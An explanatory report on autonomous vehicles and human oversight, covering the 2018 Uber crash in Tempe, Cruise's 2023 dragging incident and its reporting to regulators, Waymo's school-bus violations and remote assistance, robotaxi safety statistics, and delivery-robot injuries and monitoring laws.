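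The NTSB thinks an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. It estimates that such a driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much easier to see there than on the video of the crash, in which Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before the impact. A police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

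### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by not adequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators, or guarding against automation complacency, and it traced all three failings to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

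The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign fault, and the law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Still, naming one person's conduct as the probable cause and a company's decisions as contributing factors can easily look like a ranking of blame.

Several of those decisions made Vasquez's lapse more dangerous. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people. A second person in Uber's car could have spotted Herzberg, and might also have discouraged Vasquez from watching television.

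Uber could also catch operators using phones by checking video from inside the cars, but managers usually watched it only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because managers checked so rarely, they may have missed many more. Uber therefore knew about the problem before the crash, but it had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety.

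### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency is one of the better-established problems in the study of automation. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. As a machine improves and needs help less often, the person watching it becomes less likely to step in when help is needed.

Suppose a car needs help for a few seconds once every 1,000 hours, and its operator spends a third of the time looking down. On average, she will miss one of those moments every 3,000 hours, or about once in a year and a half of full-time work. The rest of the time, looking away has no visible consequence, so she comes to believe it is safe.

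Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening and the NTSB found no sign of fatigue, so a long shift doesn't explain what happened. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber had become complacent too, and that it had removed the second person partly because testing was going so well.

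### Why a takeover needs time

A person who has looked away cannot take over the moment she looks up. She has to find the hazard, recognise it, judge where it is going and decide whether to brake or steer before she can move her hands or feet. At 44 mph, a car travels about 20 metres every second. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and touched the wheel almost exactly when the car hit Herzberg. The alert sounded after she had looked up, too late to help.

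About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the car sounded an alert because the software was about to hand back control, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She was evidently able to respond to an alert that came in time. She might have reacted faster if there had been danger, but three seconds is fifteen times as long as the warning she got before the crash. The earlier alert may also have encouraged a bad habit, because an operator who hears a sound whenever the software hands back control could come to assume that silence means everything is fine.

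### Trusting a robot that has already failed

Complacency is closely related to overtrust, which means underestimating how likely a robot is to make a mistake or how much harm the mistake could do. Researchers tested for overtrust in a staged fire. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and made obvious mistakes on the way with some of them. While the participant was in the room with the door closed, smoke filled the corridor and set off the fire alarms. The robot then directed the participant away from the route they had come in by, and contradicted an emergency exit sign.

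Ninety-five percent of participants followed the robot or stayed beside it. Some did so even though a member of the research team had apologised and told them it was broken. Most said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program a robot to lead people astray.

In another experiment, Booth and colleagues had a robot wait at the locked door of a student dormitory and ask people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time. When the robot was carrying food, people on their own let it in about 80% of the time. Fifteen participants suspected the robot might be a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

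Neither experiment closely matches the situation in Tempe. The participants had no training and had to decide quickly whether to obey a robot, whereas Vasquez had three weeks of training and failed to watch one. But the fire experiment casts doubt on the common safeguard of telling people that a machine is unreliable and expecting them to act accordingly. Uber's training covered the limits of its software, but at least 18 of its operators still used their phones.

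### The prosecutions

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which would normally have handled the case, had worked with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, another Arizona county took over the decision on whether to charge anyone. In March 2019, that county's chief prosecutor wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons in the letter. She returned the rest of the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

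Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber shared the blame, because a crash was only a matter of time once the company put her in the car alone, Newsday reports.

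Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme soon after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported, and the state's governor suspended its permission to test there. Because of the settlement, no court examined Uber's design decisions in a lawsuit by the family. In the Holbrook case, the judge let product claims go ahead because the line's designer had foreseen that workers might take a shortcut. The family could have made a similar argument against Uber, which had foreseen both jaywalkers and operators who used their phones.

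### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people can play a similar role for machines. When an automated system fails, the public and the courts may wrongly hold the nearest person responsible, even though that person had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Her other examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed.

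Companies often reassure people that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. In a talk summarized in *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Elish objects that shared control is in practice spread across many people, which makes it harder to say who is accountable.

Much of what happened in Tempe supports her. Uber built a car that depended on a person to intervene in an emergency, then removed most of what could have made intervention more likely or less necessary. It switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, took away the second operator and rarely checked the cameras. It gave the remaining operator a task that people do very badly, according to research the NTSB cites. After the predictable failure, the operator was convicted of a crime, while the company received a letter clearing it. Replacing Vasquez with another operator would have left all these weaknesses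 in place.

The case against calling her a scapegoat is also strong. Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, but Vasquez could have taken full control at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel. Uber paid her mainly to watch the road. She had passed the training and knew that the company banned phones. Complacency can explain why someone's mind wanders during a dull task, but it is a weaker excuse for playing a television show. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of complacency, but it also describes one long glance as deliberate. If operators bear no responsibility for choices like these, employing them as a safeguard makes little sense.

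On the evidence, Vasquez did neglect a duty she had accepted, so she was not an innocent scapegoat. Elish is more persuasive about how the blame was divided. On the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The camera system that Uber installed after the crash sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It would probably have warned her long before Herzberg stepped into the road. The people who decided to do without such a system also neglected a duty, and none of them was charged.

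### When it is fair to blame a supervisor

It is fair to blame a supervisor only if she had the power to stop the machine and enough time to use it. Vasquez had both, but she had enough time only because the road was straight and well lit. If Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked van, even an attentive operator might not have had time to prevent the crash, and it would have been wrong to blame the operator just for being in the driver's seat.

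A supervisor also needs to know when the machine is depending on her. Uber taught operators about the software's limits, but the car gave no alert during the second in which it held back the brakes and left it to the operator to act.

People must also be able to do the job for a whole shift. Employers can't expect unbroken attention from someone who has nothing to do, so they have to plan for lapses. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. These measures would also make it fairer to blame an operator who still chose to watch a phone. But most people couldn't avoid losing focus for a few seconds while their eyes are on the road, and responsibility for that kind of lapse belongs mainly with whoever designed the job.

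Philosophers call similar requirements "meaningful human control." These requirements are harder to meet when the person is not in the vehicle, as with the remote assistant who gave a robotaxi a wrong answer in Austin.

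## Robotaxis with nobody aboard: San Francisco 2023 and Austin 2026

Rafaela Vasquez could have stopped Uber's car by touching the brake. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it has to reach a safe state by itself when something goes wrong. Anyone helping it works from an office that may be thousands of miles away. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi's software chose the wrong safe state and badly injured a woman. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove on after a person in an office gave it a wrong answer.

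### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause, and published the findings in January 2024. Before the first collision, the robotaxi's software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. After the robotaxi hit her, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map.

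### A safe state for the wrong situation

Pulling over is a common minimal risk condition and usually a sensible one. After a puncture or a scraped door, a car that stays in its lane may cause another collision or hold up an ambulance. But the right response depends on what has gone wrong, so the software has to identify the problem first. In San Francisco, a single misclassification caused the car to start moving again.

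A human driver who saw someone disappear under the front of the car would probably have stayed put until they knew where she was, without needing to decide whether the impact was frontal or from the side. Engineers can write a similar rule into the software, so that after any contact with a person the car stays still until a human has checked. But cars will then block the road more often. Cutting the power is almost always the right response on a fenced production line, but a car stopped in the street can get in the way of the people coming to help.

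### What Cruise told the regulators

The morning after the crash, Cruise staff briefed several authorities, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman.

Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging at meetings with officials, then wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. In early communications with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune (2024). The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed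 their car for the first collision.

These details come mostly from a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. The firm's conclusion about intent also became harder to accept in November 2024, when Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

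The DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. During 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500 and NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million. With the criminal fine, the penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise reported or failed to report and none for the design that made the car move. Humanoid Liability's *Cruise Robotaxi Shutdown*, a page on a legal information site, puts the settlement with the injured woman at $8–12 million. Cruise's chief executive and at least eleven other people left, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

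In Tempe, the operator was convicted and prosecutors cleared the company. Cruise had no operator in the car to serve as a moral crumple zone, so the consequences fell on the company and its managers. The penalties for poor reporting also matter more than they may seem to, because when a car has no driver, its sensor recordings may be the best evidence of a crash, and the company controls them.

### What fire and police services have reported

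San Francisco's firefighters had complained about driverless cars before the Cruise crash. In 2023, the fire department logged dozens of incidents in which the cars blocked fire engines or drove into emergency scenes, and its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, argued that the robotaxi services were not ready to expand.

A blackout in December 2025 caused similar trouble on a larger scale. Robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stalled at junchtions where the traffic lights had gone out. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an article on a news aggregator. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote assistant a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that a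 backlog formed.

Police have also had trouble getting cars with no driver to obey them. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway while debris was cleared. A Waymo car tried to get past the patrol cars, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). In May, police chased another Waymo car, with a couple inside, through a construction zone, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

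The Verge Today notes that blocked junctions and delayed fire engines rarely appear in official crash statistics because NHTSA requires companies to report collisions. A robotaxi fleet with an excellent crash record could therefore still make a fire more dangerous.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, which in Texas means that other drivers must stop and wait. A Waymo car with nobody in it was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, gives this sequence:

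1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

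Nobody was hurt. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus, but the Waymo car had been behaving correctly until it received the answer.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A one-word answer also gave the assistant no way to express doubt. A safer design would keep the car still until the assistant confirmed that the bus had switched off its lights and pulled in its arms.

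### The recall and the doubts about it

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars were passing school buses, but that was due to a different fault, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the actions of other road users, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

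Waymo recorded the first such case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October and corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on 2 December to issue a formal recall and filed it on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The recall fault and the January incident show two weaknesses in remote assistance. In autumn 2025, the cars moved off without needing an answer from a remote assistant, so an assistant had no chance to correct them. In January, the software requested help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. Fixing how the software treats priority vehicles would not have prevented that error.

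NHTSA had been investigating Waymo since October 2025, starting with a case in which a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. NHTSA (2025) considered it highly likely that there had been earlier incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* by Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years.

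In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders.

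Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school bus violations may be ten times worse than human drivers'. He does not show his calculation, and a fair comparison would require data on how often each group encounters a stopped school bus. His complaint that Waymo's corrections failed is better supported, because the January incident happened almost two months after Waymo finished updating its cars.

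### What remote assistants do

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, but none would say how often people step in to help the vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Markey is a critic of the industry and the report's language is harsh, but its facts come mainly from the companies' letters.

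Waymo gave the fullest public description in its letter to Markey. Its assistants work as a pool rather than watching particular cars. When a car sends a request, the system passes it to someone with the right training. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. An assistant usually answers within seconds, but in most cases the car has already resolved the question by then. A more senior team in the United States deals with crashes and talks to the police.

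This arrangement spares assistants the long, dull watch that Vasquez had, but it leaves nobody to catch the mistakes that the software misses.

Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. They may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot exceed 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used it outside training.

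Markey also asked about the delay in the connection between car and assistant. The table gives the delay in one direction, in milliseconds.

| Company | Where assistants work | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | United States | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | United States | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | United States | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | None reported |
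| Nuro | United States | 200 | None reported |
| Tesla | United States | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | United States and the Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) | None reported |
| Zoox | United States | None reported | 333 |

No federal rule limits this delay. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, Tesla's maximum for remote driving, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. The delay matters much less when a remote assistant only answers a question, since reading and considering the question takes far longer. Tesla's delay is the most important missing figure because Tesla is the company that acknowledges driving cars remotely.

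About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. The other companies require a US licence, except for a few Motional employees whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. The Austin mistake is weak evidence against overseas staff, because the assistant who made it was in Michigan, but it is still reasonable to want assistants who know American traffic law.

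Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. This is believable when the advice is to take a certain path, since the vehicle can check the path for obstacles, but less convincing when the vehicle requests help with a question of fact. The Waymo car in Austin requested help deciding whether the bus's signals were active, so it was in a poor position to reject the answer.

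### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo (2026) states that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That works out at roughly 43 cars per assistant. (In its letter to Markey, Waymo gave both numbers and then described its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.)

The ratio does show that people are not secretly driving the cars, since seventy people could not steer thousands of cars through traffic. Human Progress, a site that takes a favourable view of the technology, makes this argument and adds that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars.

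The ratio doesn't show how much help the cars need. Waymo's cars were making 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 trips an hour for each assistant on duty. If a request takes 30 seconds, an assistant can handle up to 120 an hour, so the same staffing could fit anything from almost no requests to more than three per trip. Waymo withheld the number of requests per trip or per mile, the only figure that could show which is true. It says that the rate has fallen over time and that the raw number is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because most requests resolve themselves. Waymo could meet that objection by publishing the number of answers that changed what a car did.

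An average of 43 cars per assistant may be manageable on a normal afternoon but far too many in a blackout, when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote workers.

### Who gets the ticket

A 2017 Texas law, Section 545.453 of the Transportation Code, treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. The legal operator in Austin was therefore Waymo, not the assistant in Michigan.

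California's law was less clear. It defines the operator of an autonomous car as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the system to engage. But police write tickets for moving violations to a human driver, so officers had nobody to ticket when they stopped an empty car. A 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, allowed officers to send manufacturers notices of noncompliance starting in July 2026 and required manufacturers to forward them to the DMV. According to Freedom Bunker, the DMV adopted rules in April 2026 that let police cite the companies and let the department restrict part of a fleet's operations. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 addresses who is responsible for a self-driving car.

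A fine that would hurt a private driver means little to a company the size of Alphabet, but Koopman argues that licensing is the bigger difference. A person who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence, but when Koopman wrote, he could find no consequence for Waymo from state regulators. He suggests a points system that would force a company to stop operating in certain conditions after repeated violations.

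On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles to correct the fault. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways until the company shows that it has solved the problem, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other cities too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars still operate on ordinary streets, where they make more than half a million trips a week.

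### Do robotaxis crash less than people?

Incidents like these have to be weighed against the crashes that human drivers cause, and the evidence from that comparison favours Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company. In one, covering 7.1 million miles with no human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. A later one covered 56.7 million miles and found that, of 11 types of crash, collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most.

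The researchers compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. For Waymo, they count the crashes that the company must report to NHTSA. For human drivers, they use crash and mileage data from the areas where Waymo operates. They count every crash regardless of fault, which avoids arguments over blame but means that Waymo's total includes crashes where someone else hit its car. People often don't report minor bumps, so the comparison is most reliable for crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag.

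Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026, which cover about 271 million miles in five areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, about 78 instead of 435. Even if the estimate for human drivers were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have had far fewer serious crashes.

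These are the company's own calculations, but two other studies support them. An insurance-claims study that Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re also found large reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* examines only the mix of crash types, across all the companies that report to NHTSA. If junction crashes fall more than other crashes, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and the paper finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's results. This method needs no mileage figures, but without them it cannot measure how often robotaxis crash.

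Critics make several fair points about the limits of the figures. Analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results don't extend to snowy rural roads. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver. A car can also cause harm without hitting anyone, as the emergency services' complaints show.

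### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. She had minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital by ambulance, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

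The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911, and the car did not move until the assistant later directed it to the kerb. Cruise's car in San Francisco, by contrast, had moved by itself while a woman was underneath it.

Waymo said that its car had braked to less than 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the impact at 14 mph would have had about five times as much energy, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed.

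But the model compares how quickly a person and a computer brake once a child appears. It doesn't assess whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough in those conditions. Even if Waymo is right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, the car may have been going too fast.

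### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful numbers. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND showed this in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same underlying rate r as human drivers, the probability that it covers n miles without a death is:

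P(no deaths) = e^(−r × n)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this probability must fall to 5%. That happens when r × n is about 3, so n is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. One death within those miles raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the lower figure, and its fleet has been involved in at least one fatal crash, counting crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo was not to blame, but the injury count includes crashes regardless of fault, so the death count should too. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so one or two deaths more or fewer would change the result completely.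 The national rate also includes rural roads, where crashes tend to be deadlier, so it is probably a lenient standard for cars that mostly drive in cities.

The calculation also assumes that the driving software stays the same. Koopman argues that a safety record built up with old software may not apply to new software. The fault behind the school bus recall, for example, appeared only with the August 2025 release. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, but it began replacing the August release after 11 weeks.

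## Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry meals and groceries along the pavement, navigating with cameras, sensors and GPS. Starship Technologies, one company that runs them, offered deliveries on more than 60 university campuses. King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, reports that it is now moving its fleet of 1,200 robots to cities. A delivery robot can do far less damage than a robotaxi, but it travels where people walk, and some of those people can't easily get out of its way.

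### The collision at Arizona State University

On the morning of 22 September 2023, a Starship robot knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, outside a university garage in Tempe, Arizona. The best evidence is the police report by Van Buhler (2023), the campus officer who found her on the ground. It includes an analyst's description of two security videos.

The robot was waiting to cross the garage exit. It moved forward about four feet (1.2 metres), then backed up to where it had started as a car tried to turn in. It soon set off again and passed Perez, who began to walk behind it. It suddenly reversed and knocked her onto her back. It drove forward several feet, then reversed towards her again as she lay there.

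The analyst wrote that the robot stopped before it could hit Perez a second time. Some news reports, including *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (Carey, 2026), say it hit her twice. The confusion may come from Van Buhler's description of the collision as the second time the robot changed direction, the first being when it backed away from the car. He saw nothing in front of the robot when it hit Perez, and his report doesn't establish why it reversed.

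Van Buhler recorded that Perez had a cut about four inches (10 cm) long near her elbow, back pain and trouble walking. He found no crime. A Starship representative asked for Perez's details to offer her insurance information and "promo codes".

According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), Starship gave the police video from the robot. The police report records only that the company expected to have footage about 24 hours after its robots returned to their dock, and that Van Buhler planned to add a supplement when the footage arrived.

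### What Perez alleges and how Starship answers

Perez is suing Starship for negligence and strict product liability. The strict liability claim would let her recover damages for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. She alleges that the robot's software and sensors were defective and that Starship was using the campus as a testing ground, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). She is also suing an unnamed remote operator, who she claims either failed to step in or steered the robot into her.

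Her lawyers told KYMA that a spinal fracture had left her with a lifelong impairment. The police report doesn't mention a fracture, but Van Buhler wrote his account within three hours of arriving, so the omission is weak evidence against her claim.

Carey reports that Starship argues the harm was caused by Perez's own negligence, injuries she already had and a third party. Medical records will be needed to settle whether earlier injuries played a part. The negligence claim looks weak on the video evidence, because Perez let the robot pass before she crossed behind it. Starship could reply that the robot had already backed up once in the previous few minutes, though nothing in the police report indicates that she noticed.

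The court will most likely hear the case in early 2027, though news outlets disagree about the date. Mehr News' *روبات حمل مرسوله یک پیرزن را به زمین انداخت*, an Iranian report that cites the Independent, gives early 2027 for a jury trial. Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*, from Serbia, puts the first hearing in February 2027. The Russian site Mail.ru's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* gives the start of "next year, 2026", which must be an error because the story is from July 2026.

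### What Arizona law requires

Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer, told KYMA that Arizona requires at least $100,000 of insurance on each robot and a person monitoring it. FOX 10 Phoenix reported that each robot must have an agent who "actively monitors" it. The statute is less strict than these accounts suggest about both insurance and monitoring.

The Arizona Legislature's *28-1228. Insurance* requires a company to carry at least $100,000 of general liability insurance for damages from "the operation of the device". Carey wrongly gives the figure as $10,000. The text doesn't require a separate $100,000 for every robot, though a lawyer could argue over the singular "device". The cost of a serious spinal injury could easily exceed the minimum.

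The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* lets a company run a delivery robot only if a human agent is "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over it. The agent can be capable of monitoring the robot without watching it and, because of the word "or", need not be able to steer it. The legislature's *28-1224. Operation requirements* goes further by requiring that a robot "be monitored or controlled" so that it doesn't unreasonably interfere with pedestrians and other traffic. But it sets no minimum level of attention and no limit on how many robots one person may watch.

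Arizona legislators had stricter wording available. The Arizona State Senate's *personal delivery devices*, a 2020 summary of the bill behind these rules, describes an existing law that called for an owner's "active monitoring" of a different machine, a cargo carrier that stays within 25 feet (7.6 metres) of its owner. The rules for delivery robots don't use that phrase.

Starship counts as the robot's operator, but only for traffic law. A robot must yield to pedestrians, and Perez alleges that Starship broke this rule. Whether Starship must pay for her injuries depends on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

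### When one person watches several robots

A Starship employee told Van Buhler that 19 robots were out that day. The police report doesn't record how many people were watching them. If one person had looked at each in turn for equal time, the chance that they were looking at the robot that reversed when it did so would have been about 5%, compared with 20% if there had been five robots.

Even an operator watching the right robot might not have had time to intervene. A robot reversing at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, may travel more than a metre before the operator notices and stops it. Remote monitoring is therefore poor protection against sudden movements, and the robot itself has to check that nobody is behind it.

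A remote operator could do much more about what happens after a collision. The robot in Tempe moved several times after knocking Perez down, and a car nearly hit it as it left. If it had stopped after the first contact and alerted an operator, the operator could have checked the video before it moved again. The robot would have to detect the contact first. Stopping is a safer fallback for a delivery robot than for a robotaxi, because a small machine on a pavement blocks less.

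One person can cover many machines if the machines wait for an answer, as Waymo's cars do, with about 43 per assistant. But calling this active monitoring would be misleading. The phrase should mean that someone has live video of the robot and can stop it immediately, at least while it does something risky such as reversing or crossing a driveway.

### Hidden workers in Seoul

Some robots that look unsupervised have a person walking behind them. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) describe "staged autonomy" in two Seoul districts with government-supported robot trials. They spent more than 120 hours over two weeks following robots on their routes. They interviewed the robots' field operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses, and had more than 30 informal conversations with people who regularly shared the streets with the robots, such as couriers, cleaners and residents.

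The field operators wore ordinary clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. They carried phones and controllers to change a robot's route or speed and to deal with faults. In the morning they drove the robots by hand to their waiting places. When a customer came to collect an order, the operators hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer had trouble.

Shop staff also had extra work. A motorcycle courier collects food inside the shop, but staff had to carry it outside and load it into the robot. They also had to check a separate app, which kept beeping if they were slow to open the lid. If an order was too big for one robot, they split it between several. Most owners valued the publicity more than the extra sales.

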